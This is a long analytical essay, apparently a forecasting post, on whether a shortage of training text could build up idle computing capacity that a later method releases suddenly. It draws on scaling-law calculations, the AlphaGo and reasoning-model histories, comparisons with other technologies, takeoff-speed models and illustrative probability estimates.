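Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to separate the gains from training from the gains from longer reasoning by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its presumed starting point, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With its reasoning mode off, the newer model showed about half of the total improvement, so they credited roughly half to training and half to longer reasoning. They cautioned that even with reasoning off, the newer model's answers were about twice as long as the older model's.

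Toby Ord used the same data to correct for length. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, and read off what it would have scored with answers as short as the older model's. Any gain that remained at equal length came from training, and the rest came from longer reasoning, which used up to 30 times as many tokens.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
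|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This comparison covers one pair of models, and Anthropic has not confirmed that one was developed from the other. Dividing the gain between longer reasoning and training is also somewhat artificial. Most of the gain appeared with longer reasoning, but the older model could not have got the same benefit just by writing 30 times as much. Reinforcement learning made the gain possible by teaching the newer model how to use the extra length.

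In this respect the switch did release the "test-time compute overhang" that Aschenbrenner had described. The compute for longer answers already existed, and a new training method made it useful. But each hard question then took many times more compute, so the gain depended on how many chips a company could spare for its customers.

### Was a shortage of text to blame?

A lack of text probably contributed only a little to the disappointments of 2024. Developers found enough text for much larger datasets in 2025, and even the largest disclosed datasets used less than half of the estimated usable stock.

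A shortage this early would also have done little harm. For a tenfold increase in compute like GPT-4.5's, the corrected Chinchilla law predicts only a small penalty for having no new text, and OpenAI surely had some. GPT-4 had used something like a hundred times the compute of GPT-3, so people should have expected a smaller improvement from GPT-4.5 regardless. Good text may have become scarce before text in general did, which would explain why OpenAI tried synthetic data, but Orion would probably have disappointed people even with enough of it.

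The order of events also differs from the scenario. OpenAI had released a working alternative before the public heard of any trouble with pretraining, so there was no long wait for one. Reinforcement learning also didn't need a stock of spare chips, because it started from a small base and developers scaled it up gradually through 2025.

The episode therefore combined a modest jump, equal to nine months to just over a year of progress at the earlier rate, with progress two to three times as fast in mathematics and programming. It supports the idea that a new kind of training can lift progress above its old trend for at least two years. It is weak evidence that a breakthrough can release stored-up progress, because there was little shortage of text and no large backlog of idle capacity.

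### Did Go leap off its trend?

The record of Go programs contains a much bigger jump, and self-play was part of the method behind it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper rates several programs on the same Elo scale:

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Main source of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | 2000s | About 400 | Rules written by people |
| Crazy Stone | About 2015 | About 1,900 | Search with simulated games |
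| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | Human games, self-play and search |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | The same |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | The same, with a better design |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | Self-play and search |

Go programs improved by roughly 150 points a year over the decade or so between GNU Go and Crazy Stone. The first AlphaGo was more than 1,200 points above Crazy Stone, which is about eight years of progress at that rate. Programs gained another 2,000 points in the next two years, so Go had both a large jump and much faster improvement afterward.

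Dropping human games accounted for little of this. AlphaGo Zero was only 327 points above AlphaGo Master, the smallest step between versions of AlphaGo, although that step started from the highest level. The largest step, from Crazy Stone to the first AlphaGo, came from combining neural networks, human games, self-play and search.

Some of the jump also came from money and hardware. Small teams had written most of the earlier programs, and the field had never had a rich developer. AlphaGo had a large company behind it and used 176 graphics chips to play Fan Hui. Language models already have the largest budgets in computing, so a new method cannot get the same boost from a rich developer entering the field.

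### What other technologies did

AI Impacts has studied past technologies for sudden jumps and overhangs. It measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress it would have taken at the earlier rate, and normally counts ten years or more as a discontinuity. By that standard, the first AlphaGo came close and the first reasoning models did not, though the index used for the reasoning models starts in 2023, so there is no long trend to compare them with.

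AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for cases that resemble a pause in AI. The author searched 21 case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 cost and production curves, several hundred graphs in all. To count as an overhang, a technology had to grow steadily, pause, and then grow rapidly back to its old trend. The pause also had to come from outside the technology, for example from a war or a ban, while some important input kept improving. The author found no good example. Sudden jumps were uncommon, and they more often followed accelerating progress than a pause.

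The nearest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once people put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars, so jet engines could go unused in them for years. Engineers would probably have adopted them earlier in a more valuable technology.

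Computing hardware, AI's main input, no longer improves whether or not AI does, so it is not a reason to treat AI as a different case. Video game sales originally funded the development of graphics chips, and when researchers used two of them to train the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, it beat its rivals by a wide margin. Spending on AI now funds most of the progress in AI chips. AI Impacts points out that AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for Google's specialised AI chips, whereas fast cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines. A long stall in AI would therefore slow its hardware much more than a stall in motor racing slowed jet engines.

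The negative answer applies less directly to a data wall, because AI Impacts excluded pauses caused by technical difficulty. It did find such pauses in two technologies. Progress in particle accelerators slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up again with the next. Optical cables came closest of all to the pattern, with steady growth, a pause, and then rapid growth that fully caught up with the earlier trend.

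Most generations of optical cable needed one important change and followed fairly smoothly from the generation before. The fourth needed three changes at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. RLVR was more like an ordinary generation, since it gave useful results soon after developers first applied it to language models. The cable history suggests that a late and sudden recovery from a text shortage would be more likely if several advances, such as reliable judges and tasks that last for weeks, were of little use until developers had all of them.

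## How large and how sudden would the release be?

The size of a release depends on how much computing capacity builds up during the shortage, how much of it developers use in the meantime, and how good the new method is. Nobody can know these in advance, but a worked example based on published scaling laws helps show which matter most.

### What the backlog is worth

If a developer's capacity grows g times a year and the shortage lasts T years, the developer ends up with

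g^T

times the capacity it had at the start. Growth of 2.5 times a year, the recent rate for chips sold worldwide, gives 6.25 times after two years. Growth of 3.55 times a year, the recent rate for the largest training systems, gives 12.6 times. The largest training run can grow by at most this much, because the developer also needs chips for customers and experiments.

When text is plentiful and a developer divides extra compute between model size and text in the best way, reducible loss shrinks in proportion to

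C^(−ab/(a + b))

where C is compute, and a and b are the exponents for model size and text in the Chinchilla law. The original exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues were 0.339 and 0.285. With these, 6.25 times the compute removes 25% of the reducible loss and 12.6 times removes 32%. The corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, 0.348 and 0.366, raise these figures to 28% and 36%. Changing both corrected exponents by their standard error of 0.02 moves the results by less than two percentage points.

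During the shortage, a developer would at least have trained larger models on the old text, so part of that gain would already have been achieved before the breakthrough. The table subtracts this part, calculated with the corrected exponents. The last two columns give the remaining gain as a multiple of compute and as months of growth in compute at the same rate.

| Shortage | Backlog | Loss removed with plentiful text | Loss removed by larger models on old text | Release, in compute | Release, in months |
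|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years at 2.5× a year | 6.25× | 28% | 24% | 1.3× | 4 |
| 2 years at 3.55× | 12.6× | 36% | 30% | 1.7× | 5 |
| 3 years at 2.5× | 15.6× | 39% | 32% | 1.9× | 8 |
| 3 years at 3.55× | 45× | 49% | 38% | 3.2× | 11 |

A breakthrough after a two-year shortage would therefore release four or five months of progress. It would release the full two years' worth only if the extra chips had done nothing useful during the shortage.

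These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on some of their assumptions. The table assumes that repeating text has no benefit. A developer needs only 3.4 times as much text to make the best use of 12.6 times the compute, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that four passes over the data are almost as good as four times the text. Repetition would then leave almost nothing to release. The law from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis implies a much smaller benefit: for a model with 2 trillion parameters and 40 trillion unique tokens, even unlimited repetition is worth only about 14% more text. That is a long extrapolation from small models, but if it is right, repetition would change the table very little.

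The table also assumes that the developer has the ideal amount of text when the shortage begins. With very sparse models, it might have only a quarter of that amount. If repeating the text also did not help, the release after two years would be worth 21 or 22 months of growth in compute, because it would make up the initial shortfall as well. The size of that shortfall may therefore matter more than how fast developers accumulate chips.

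Making the new data also uses up some of the backlog. Under the formula for the compute used in rewriting, a developer whose model writes 70% of its own training text has only about two thirds of its compute left for training. In the first row of the table, the compute needed to write the text would outweigh the benefit of having it. A writing model a tenth the size of the model being trained would use less than 5% of the compute. Roberts and colleagues count all the compute used for writing against a single training run, but a developer could reuse the text for several models. Guesses reported by Transformer put data generation at about 20% of compute, so developers may already be using part of the compute this would require.

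Methods that throw away most of what they produce use much more compute. If a model writes ten tokens for every one it keeps and trains on, about three quarters of the compute goes to writing. That would cancel the release in every row of the table unless the kept tokens were better than human text.

The scaling law becomes less reliable at the frontier. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) warns that with enough compute, loss gets so close to its floor, E, that the law is no longer useful for choosing between training runs. For a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the corrected law predicts a reducible loss of about 0.02, which is less than the standard error of 0.03 on E. The percentages in the table can be right only if the exponents hold far beyond the scale of the experiments used to estimate them.

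### Catch-up or overshoot?

If the new data is only as good as human text, a complete release is a catch-up, which brings the developer to the level it would have reached with plentiful text. An overshoot takes the developer past that level. The developer might also resume its old pace from a lower level, without catching up.

To gauge how fast catch-up could be, AI Impacts suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the same amount of compute in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute accounts for most of a model's capability, and a backlog of chips could produce a fast catch-up. If it would have been much weaker, developers also need what they learn from years of training successively larger models. Some algorithmic improvements are worthwhile only at larger scales, so a developer that has never trained at those scales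 may not have found them.

In a comparable case, nuclear plants were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety regulation made them more expensive to build. AI Impacts notes that people who want to loosen the rules hope to bring costs back to their 1960s level. They do not expect costs to drop immediately to where the old trend would have put them by now.

Progress would overshoot the old trend only if the new data were better than human text. Under the scaling law, if each new token teaches a model as much as m human-written tokens, the effect is the same as having m times the compute. If a developer's compute grows by a factor of 3.55 a year and each new token is worth three human-written ones, the developer would end up about ten months ahead of the old trend. Progress would then continue at the old rate, unless the new method also made further increases in compute more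 beneficial.

Generating training data takes compute, which makes an overshoot harder to produce. A model that generates ten tokens for each one it keeps uses 4.3 times as much compute per training token as a model that trains on existing text. For an overshoot, each token it keeps would have to be worth more than 4.3 human-written tokens.

Data of that quality may be hard to make. Forethought argues that developers have improved their data mainly by drawing on existing human knowledge, such as by filtering web pages or paying experts for demonstrations. To go beyond the best human experts, AI has to construct better examples itself, perhaps by spending a long time on each problem. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. An overshoot is therefore most plausible in fields where results are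 easy to check, as in Go.

### Which abilities would improve?

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so a given drop in loss can improve some abilities much more than others. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis compared models trained on fresh text, repeated text and rewrites. When they plotted average test performance against loss, all the models fell on the same curve. This suggests that a given drop in loss improves average performance by the same amount whichever method produces it. But their models were small, and all the rewrites came from the same collection as the human text.

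Roberts and colleagues found that the benefit of rewrites differed greatly between subjects. When text was scarce, adding rewrites improved their largest model's performance on mathematics and code at every compute budget. On general questions, human text alone worked better at small budgets, and rewrites did better only when the budget exceeded what six passes over the human text would need.

The same contrast appeared when human text was plentiful. As compute grew, the best share of rewrites reached 100% for mathematics and code, but the fitted law levels off at 77% for general questions and 32% for varied text. Gaps in the human text explain part of this difference, but a release based on synthetic data would probably still show up much more in programming than in general knowledge.

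A small improvement in a model can have a large effect on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and the model must get all of them right, raising its success rate per step from 98% to 99% raises its chance of finishing from 13% to 37%. A release equivalent to only a few months of growth in compute could therefore seem sudden to someone who gives the model a day's programming, while someone who asks it short questions might not notice the change.

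### From discovery to a stronger model

Once somebody has discovered a new method, the remaining steps take a more predictable amount of time.

Developers would first test a new method on small models. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, pointed out that OpenAI had predicted a GPT model's performance from experiments that used 10,000 times less compute. If the new method scales as predictably, a few weeks of tests could justify a large training run.

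The developer then has to generate the data. At Tramel's prices for generating text with a 3-billion-parameter model, and a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, 100,000 H100s could produce 200 trillion tokens in 14 to 35 hours. With a model 100 times larger, this would take two to five months. Building training environments could take even longer, particularly if people have to check them or if each task lasts for days.

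The main training run usually takes months. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Runs would reach that limit in about 2027 if the trend it measured continued.

A developer in a hurry can accept a shorter training run. In Davidson's example, researchers have found improvements worth 10,000 times the compute. A three-month run would capture the full gain, while a one-month run would capture a third of it and finish two months sooner. A developer with enough spare chips to triple the number in use could also, in principle, finish the same run in a third of the time, if the chips can work together efficiently.

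The following timetable combines these estimates with guesses for the other steps:

| Step | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on small models | 1 month | 6 months |
| Making text or environments | 2 days | 5 months |
| Moving chips to the main run | No extra time | 3 months |
| Main training run | 1 month | 9 months |
| Later training and safety tests | 1 month | 3 months |
| Total | About 3 months | About 26 months |

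The slow total is the time needed if each step starts only after the previous one ends. A developer could finish sooner by moving chips while it makes the data, or by starting to train before all the data is ready.

A release within weeks would require a method that improves existing models. Davidson notes that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, often takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Better prompts and tools may require no training. However, a method that needs so little compute could have worked without a backlog of chips, so the jump would come from the method. The backlog would mainly let the developer offer the improved model to more people or run it for longer on each problem.

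New pretraining data would more likely release the backlog over about a year. A developer would try the method on a medium-sized model, fix the problems it found, and then train a larger one. If the catch-up in the second row of the backlog table took a year, that year would bring 17 months' worth of growth in compute instead of 12. Outsiders might notice faster progress without being able to identify a single jump.

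A release could also take place inside one company. According to Davidson, AI companies can roughly track how much compute their rivals will have, but software improvements are much harder to see. A company could train several intermediate models, use them for its own research and publish only the last. The public would then see one large jump where the company's staff had seen several smaller ones. Safety researchers inside the company could have studied the intermediate models, but outside auditors and governments could not have.

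### Would a weaker version come first?

The main argument for a smooth release is that new methods rarely arrive in their final form. Before anyone learns to make excellent training data, somebody will probably learn to make mediocre data, and developers with spare chips will use it straight away. By the time excellent data is available, part of the backlog will already be in use.

The scaling law strengthens this argument because the first additional text is the most valuable. In the two-year shortage that ends with 12.6 times the compute, a method that supplied a fifth of the missing text would deliver about 55% of the release, and one that supplied two fifths would deliver about 80%. These figures assume that the text is cheap and as good as human writing. Worse text would deliver less, but it could still deliver a large share of the release.

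An earlier system could use part of the backlog if the crucial idea can work partially. Some people assume the idea works either completely or not at all when they reply that any earlier system must either come before the idea and be unable to use the backlog, or come after it and already have the full advantage over older systems.

Self-play could have a threshold of this kind. Suppose that each task a model masters allows it to create r useful new tasks, each of which leads to r more. One original task then produces a total of

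1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

tasks if r is less than 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9, and it has no limit once r reaches 1. Close to that point, a slightly better method of writing or checking tasks would make an enormous difference, much as a little more uranium can start a chain reaction.

But a method can be very useful before it reaches the threshold. If tasks can substitute for text, a developer that needs 3.4 times as much material could get it with an r of about 0.7. For a large release, r would have to rise from well below 0.7 to close to 0.7 or above in a single step. This might happen if a method needed several advances that were of little use separately, as the fourth generation of optical cables did.

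If one company finds a weak version of the method and keeps it secret, its progress stays smooth while its rivals' backlogs keep growing. If the method later leaks, those rivals can all catch up quickly. The best model might then improve gradually while the number of companies with similar models rises suddenly.

A method that works only in large models is more likely to produce a sudden release. Suppose developers test new ideas with 1% of the compute of their largest runs, and a method needs as much compute as today's largest run to work at all. If compute grows 3.55 times a year, the tests will take more than three and a half years to become large enough to show that the method works, even though the chips to run it exist throughout. A developer that then tried it at full scale could gain a great deal at once.

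Small tests can also lead developers to give up on a method too early. For example, a developer that relied on the disputed forecast that rewriting stops helping at about 7 billion parameters might never try it in larger models.

Still, spare computing capacity makes a developer less likely to reject a good idea by mistake. When chips are scarce, it has to reject most ideas after a small test, but during a long shortage of text it could try many of them in large models. The spare capacity that would make a late discovery powerful therefore also makes it easier to make the discovery early.

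A smooth release could still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

### When AI does the research

A release would have larger effects if the improved models then sped up AI research. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, an organization that funds research on AI risk, models this feedback. It measures progress in the largest training run by its effective compute:

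effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Here "software" means the quality of the algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as much compute for the same result doubles effective compute.

Davidson models how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. In a simple version of the model where AI does none of the work, that increase takes about eight years. In the full model, AI helps improve software and chips and makes the economy grow faster, which brings in more investment. The median estimate is about three years, and the middle 80% of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

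A release can be added to this model as extra effective compute. A 10,000-fold increase in three years requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold a year. At that pace, a release worth 1.7 times the compute would save two months, and a completely unused backlog worth 12.6 times would save about ten. Even a large backlog therefore saves less time once AI is accelerating research this much than it would have before.

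Davidson's model cannot show whether the release itself would be sudden. The report states that it models software and compute "but not data/environments", and it assumes that AI improves continuously as researchers do more work. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* list the same omissions and describe the result as fast even though the model has no built-in discontinuities. The three-year estimate therefore supports the idea that progress could be very fast, but it is not evidence about a data shortage or what would happen when one ended.

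The effect of automated research also depends on when it begins. If AI doubles the speed of research early in the shortage, a method that would have taken three years to find might take a year and a half. With capacity growing 3.55 times a year, the backlog would reach less than 7 times the original capacity instead of 45 times. Automated research would therefore make the release smaller if it helped to find the method, but it would make the release's consequences larger if AI became useful for research only because of the method.

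A developer that had been short of text for years would have many chips on which to run AI researchers. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* explores a similar situation. It assumes that very rapid progress begins at a fixed level of ability, which a developer can reach either with many chips and poor algorithms or with fewer chips and better algorithms. The developer with more chips can run more AI researchers, and they have more algorithmic improvements left to find. In one comparison, the maximum speed of progress roughly doubled when investment caught up with its limit three times as fast beforehand. The post describes its numbers as much more illustrative than predictive.

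Progress accelerates only if each doubling of the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run takes less than twice as much work as the one before. In his talk, Davidson imagines one AI researcher that takes three months to write three papers, which together double that number. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two researchers can finish them in two months, and progress speeds up. If it takes eight, they need four months, and progress slows down.

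A shortage of data could reappear here. Forethought points out that today's models understand current AI techniques so well partly because people have written a huge number of tutorials, posts and programs about them. No such material would exist for a technique that an AI system had just invented, so AI would have to write it. Forethought gives an example in which every step takes 50% longer but progress still accelerates, and would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the total time.

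It argues that a greater threat comes from algorithms that improve only as training runs get larger. If algorithms would improve half as fast with a fixed amount of compute, research might not accelerate at all. A backlog of chips would ease this limit for a while, because researchers could keep enlarging their training runs without waiting for new data centres.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks. Making models better at learning from a few examples would not solve this, because in most cases the relevant data does not exist. If that is right, automated research could amplify a release in programming, mathematics and AI research itself, where a developer can create practice tasks on its own chips. In most other work, models would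 improve only as fast as people gave them real jobs to learn from.

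## How likely is the whole sequence?

Most published forecasts cover one part of the scenario, such as when text will run out or whether scaling will stall. Some are now old enough to check, and they give a starting point for estimating the odds of the whole sequence.

### What forecasters expected

Amodei has given some of the few numerical estimates. Villalobos and colleagues cite his 2023 estimate of a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling. In August of that year he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that data "will not be a blocker", because there were many sources and many ways to generate more. He declined to go into detail.

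In July 2025 Amodei gave a 20% or 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years, according to Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025). That figure covered every possible cause, so it does not mean that he had become more worried about data. The two years end in July 2027, and models improved quickly through the first 16 months. When Patel interviewed him again in February 2026, Amodei thought the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

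The fact that a single 10% risk has not come true is weak evidence that 10% was the right figure. Amodei also runs a company that depends on investors, which gives him a reason to sound confident.

Elon Musk erred in the other direction when he claimed in January 2025 that AI developers had already used up all human-made data (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*). That spring, Alibaba and Meta disclosed datasets of 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens, each less than half of the estimated stock of usable text.

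Silverton Consulting's *The Data Wall* recounts that Aschenbrenner treated the data wall as a serious obstacle in 2024 and suggested reinforcement learning as a way past it. Developers did turn to reinforcement learning, but they did so before text ran short.

Epoch AI has been fairly optimistic about data. Its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimates that by 2030 developers could draw on the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, including images, video and repeated text, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will pass the low figure in mid-2028 and the high one in mid-2033. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) concludes that synthetic data and other media should make enough data available for runs with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at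 the time.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov expects money to run short at about the same time as text. Training systems might become 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028. If spending then stopped rising, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. One commenter expected somewhat faster growth from better chips and more factories, which would shorten those 22 years to about 17. Another thought that progress would not obviously slow until 2031 or 2032, because improvements in algorithms lag behind compute.

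Nesov also doubted in 2025 that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would keep producing gains as developers scaled it up, and expected the answer to be mostly clear by 2028. The evidence so far suggests that it does, at least in mathematics and programming. The forecast about money is still untested. If it is right, the scenario becomes less likely, because growth in capacity would slow just as the shortage began.

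### Why Forethought expects a delay and not a halt

In September 2026 Forethought examined the related question of whether a lack of data could prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms using a roughly fixed number of chips. It concluded that a lack of data would slow the explosion but not prevent it.

The argument involves three kinds of shortage. A developer may need more data of a kind it already has (quantity), better demonstrations of the same skills (quality), or data on skills that its dataset lacks (coverage).

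Forethought thinks the quantity of data matters least. Better algorithms produce the same ability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same dataset across experiments.

Coverage becomes a problem when AI starts inventing new techniques. The argument begins when a company's AI systems, working without people, would make as much research progress as its human staff would without modern AI. Forethought expects these systems to be faster and more numerous than human researchers but to need many more examples to learn anything new. The lack of human-written material about a newly invented technique would therefore hurt them badly, and they might be worse than people at using their own invention.

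Forethought calls this slowdown a "paradigm tax". An AI system could write a few papers about its new technique and add them to the next model's training data, but a model that learns slowly would also need examples of the technique in many different programs and problems. A developer could pay to generate those examples, improve the way its models learn, or stick to familiar techniques, and each choice would slow progress. The tax disappears once models can learn a new technique from a few examples.

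The quality of training data becomes harder to improve once AI surpasses the human experts whom developers now pay for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Forethought expects a single slowdown, possibly a small one, when AI passes expert level. Data in many fields has been approaching that level for years, and progress in those fields may not have slowed.

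Whether progress still accelerates depends mainly on whether the data shortage slows later steps by a larger factor than earlier ones. In Forethought's example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a lack of data makes each step take 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months, so progress still speeds up. To cancel the acceleration, the second step would also have to take six months, six times as long as with plentiful data. The slowdown might grow as AI moves further from anything people have written about, but it would have to grow a great deal between one step and the next.

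One reader objected that research on a changing frontier requires judging which ideas are promising, and that researchers have to learn to do this from few examples. AI might therefore need to learn as efficiently as people before an intelligence explosion could start. Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, and says it has not focused on this earlier stage.

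After the explosion, AI would still have to learn thousands of ordinary jobs. Forethought expects it to have learning algorithms at least as efficient as a person's by then. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master both games, so an algorithm developed on digital tasks could also learn other kinds of work. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such data with an AI supplier that also serves their competitors. Forethought thinks exclusive deals could solve this, and guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

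The scenario's text shortage would probably come before any of this, during the stage that Forethought examined least. Under the argument, a shortage could end if AI researchers found a more efficient learning method. The argument is also a reason to expect slower progress after such a discovery than one would predict from the number of waiting chips, because nobody would have written the examples that models need to use the new method well.

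### The case for collecting far more human data

In *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), the AI researcher Will Depue argues that a lack of data is already the main thing holding AI back. He thinks pretraining plus reinforcement learning could handle most valuable work if developers had the data for it, and that today's models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as they are at programming if they had as much training material in those fields. Much of that material is in private files or in people's heads, so even a model that learned perfectly from the web would lack it.

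Depue estimates current spending on outside data at about $7 billion a year and expects it to exceed $100 billion by 2030, which would require it to nearly double every year. He considers more data-efficient methods possible but too unpredictable to plan around. One commenter preferred to let models learn on the job from a company's private data, without sending anything back to the developer.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), an essay by Patel, compares the roughly 200 million tokens a person hears and reads by adulthood with the tens to hundreds of trillions used to train frontier models. The gap is close to a million-fold, and building larger models cannot close it. By Patel's calculation from the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss, or about a seventh with the corrected constants.

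Others think experts' time is the limit. Transformer quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for frontier developers, on the shortage of people who can write good security tests: there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". His company sells such environments, but he also knows first-hand how hard the work is to speed up. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC recorded and explained their work, developers would need months of recordings and their first attempt to learn from them would fail. He expects such delays to add several years.

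*Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, argues that data has not peaked, since most of it is not public. It proposes a government-backed program to make more of it available. It also calls synthetic data a compressed form of its source. That description fits rewriting fairly well but not RLVR, where a verifier adds information that the model did not have.

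Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) supports those who stress the importance of data. It reports on small models trained with different combinations of recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer datasets cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Most of the datasets were different selections from Common Crawl, so the gains came from better use of a limited supply. If synthetic data adds little, the main source of progress in pretraining will run out. The researchers had no particular reason to expect that to happen, and they warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

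Forethought and its critics disagree mainly about timing. As Transformer describes it, one side expects AI to transform the world within months of automating its own research, and the other expects this to take perhaps five or 20 years. Neither position implies the sudden release described in the scenario. If each skill needs its own data, developers will buy that data one field at a time, and their models will improve gradually.

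### Multiplying the five conditions

For this estimate, the sequence counts as having happened if two things occur in order by the end of 2035. First, a shortage of text limits the leading developers for at least two years. Then a new method leads, within a year of its discovery, to a release worth at least a year of progress.

The probability of the whole is the probability of the first condition, times the probability of the second if the first holds, and so on:

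P = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

The inputs below are illustrative judgments, not measurements. The cautious column is for someone who doubts the scenario.

| Condition, if those above it hold | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text limits training while capacity keeps growing | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 2. No other use of the capacity gives comparable gains | 15% | 30% | 50% |
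| 3. A method arrives, but late | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 4. It soon works at frontier scale | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 5. Weaker versions have left most of the gain | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| **Whole sequence** | **0.2%** | **1.6%** | **8.4%** |

The second and fifth conditions get the lowest values because developers already have a good use for their chips in reinforcement learning, and because a method that supplied a fifth of the missing text could deliver more than half of the release. Each input differs by at most a factor of about three between the cautious and generous columns, but the results differ by a factor of 35.

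The probability also depends on how large a release has to be. If the new data is only as good as human text, the earlier calculations give a release of four to 11 months after a two- or three-year shortage, which is below the one-year bar. Lowering the bar to a few months makes the second and fifth conditions easier to meet. Raising both of their probabilities to 60% in the middle column gives 6.5% for the whole sequence.

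### Why the conditions are not independent

Each of the first two conditions makes the other less likely. Investors will pay for more capacity only while it brings good returns, so capacity will probably stop growing if no other use of the chips gives comparable gains.

Several of the others depend on how hard it is to make good training material. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the problem is fairly easy and a 40% chance that it is hard, with these illustrative figures:

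| | If easy | If hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method arrives late | 10% | 70% | 34% |
| It soon works at frontier scale | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Weaker versions have left most of the gain | 10% | 50% | 26% |

The probability of both a late arrival and a large remaining gain is 15%. Multiplying their average probabilities gives only 9%, because it ignores that both are more likely when the problem is hard. The probability of both a late arrival and quick success at frontier scale is 13%. Multiplying the averages gives 20% here, because it ignores that a hard problem makes a late arrival more likely and quick success less likely. The probability of all three is about 5% by either method, because the two errors nearly cancel.

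A longer wait similarly has two effects. It builds a larger backlog, and that backlog draws more effort to ending the shortage. The next table assumes that capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and that developers have a 30% chance of finding a method in the first year. That chance stays at 30% in the third column, but in the last column it rises by 15 percentage points a year as more researchers join the search.

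| Years of shortage | Capacity, relative to the start | Still no method, constant effort | Still no method, growing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5× | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 6.3× | 49% | 39% |
| 3 | 16× | 34% | 15% |
| 4 | 39× | 24% | 4% |

The largest backlogs are therefore the least likely, especially if effort grows. But a long failure is evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose an easy problem has a 60% chance of being solved each year and a hard one 10%, and the two are equally likely at first. After two years without success, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 84%, and the chance of solving it in the next year falls from 35% to 18%. A shortage that has lasted two years could easily last several more, if investors keep paying for chips.

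### Three other paths

Developers already use rewrites, environments, video and paid expert work, so the most likely path is that these gradually replace the missing text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. In the experiment with public datasets, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5 a year. If synthetic data and environments continue that trend, there may never be a clear date when human text stopped being enough.

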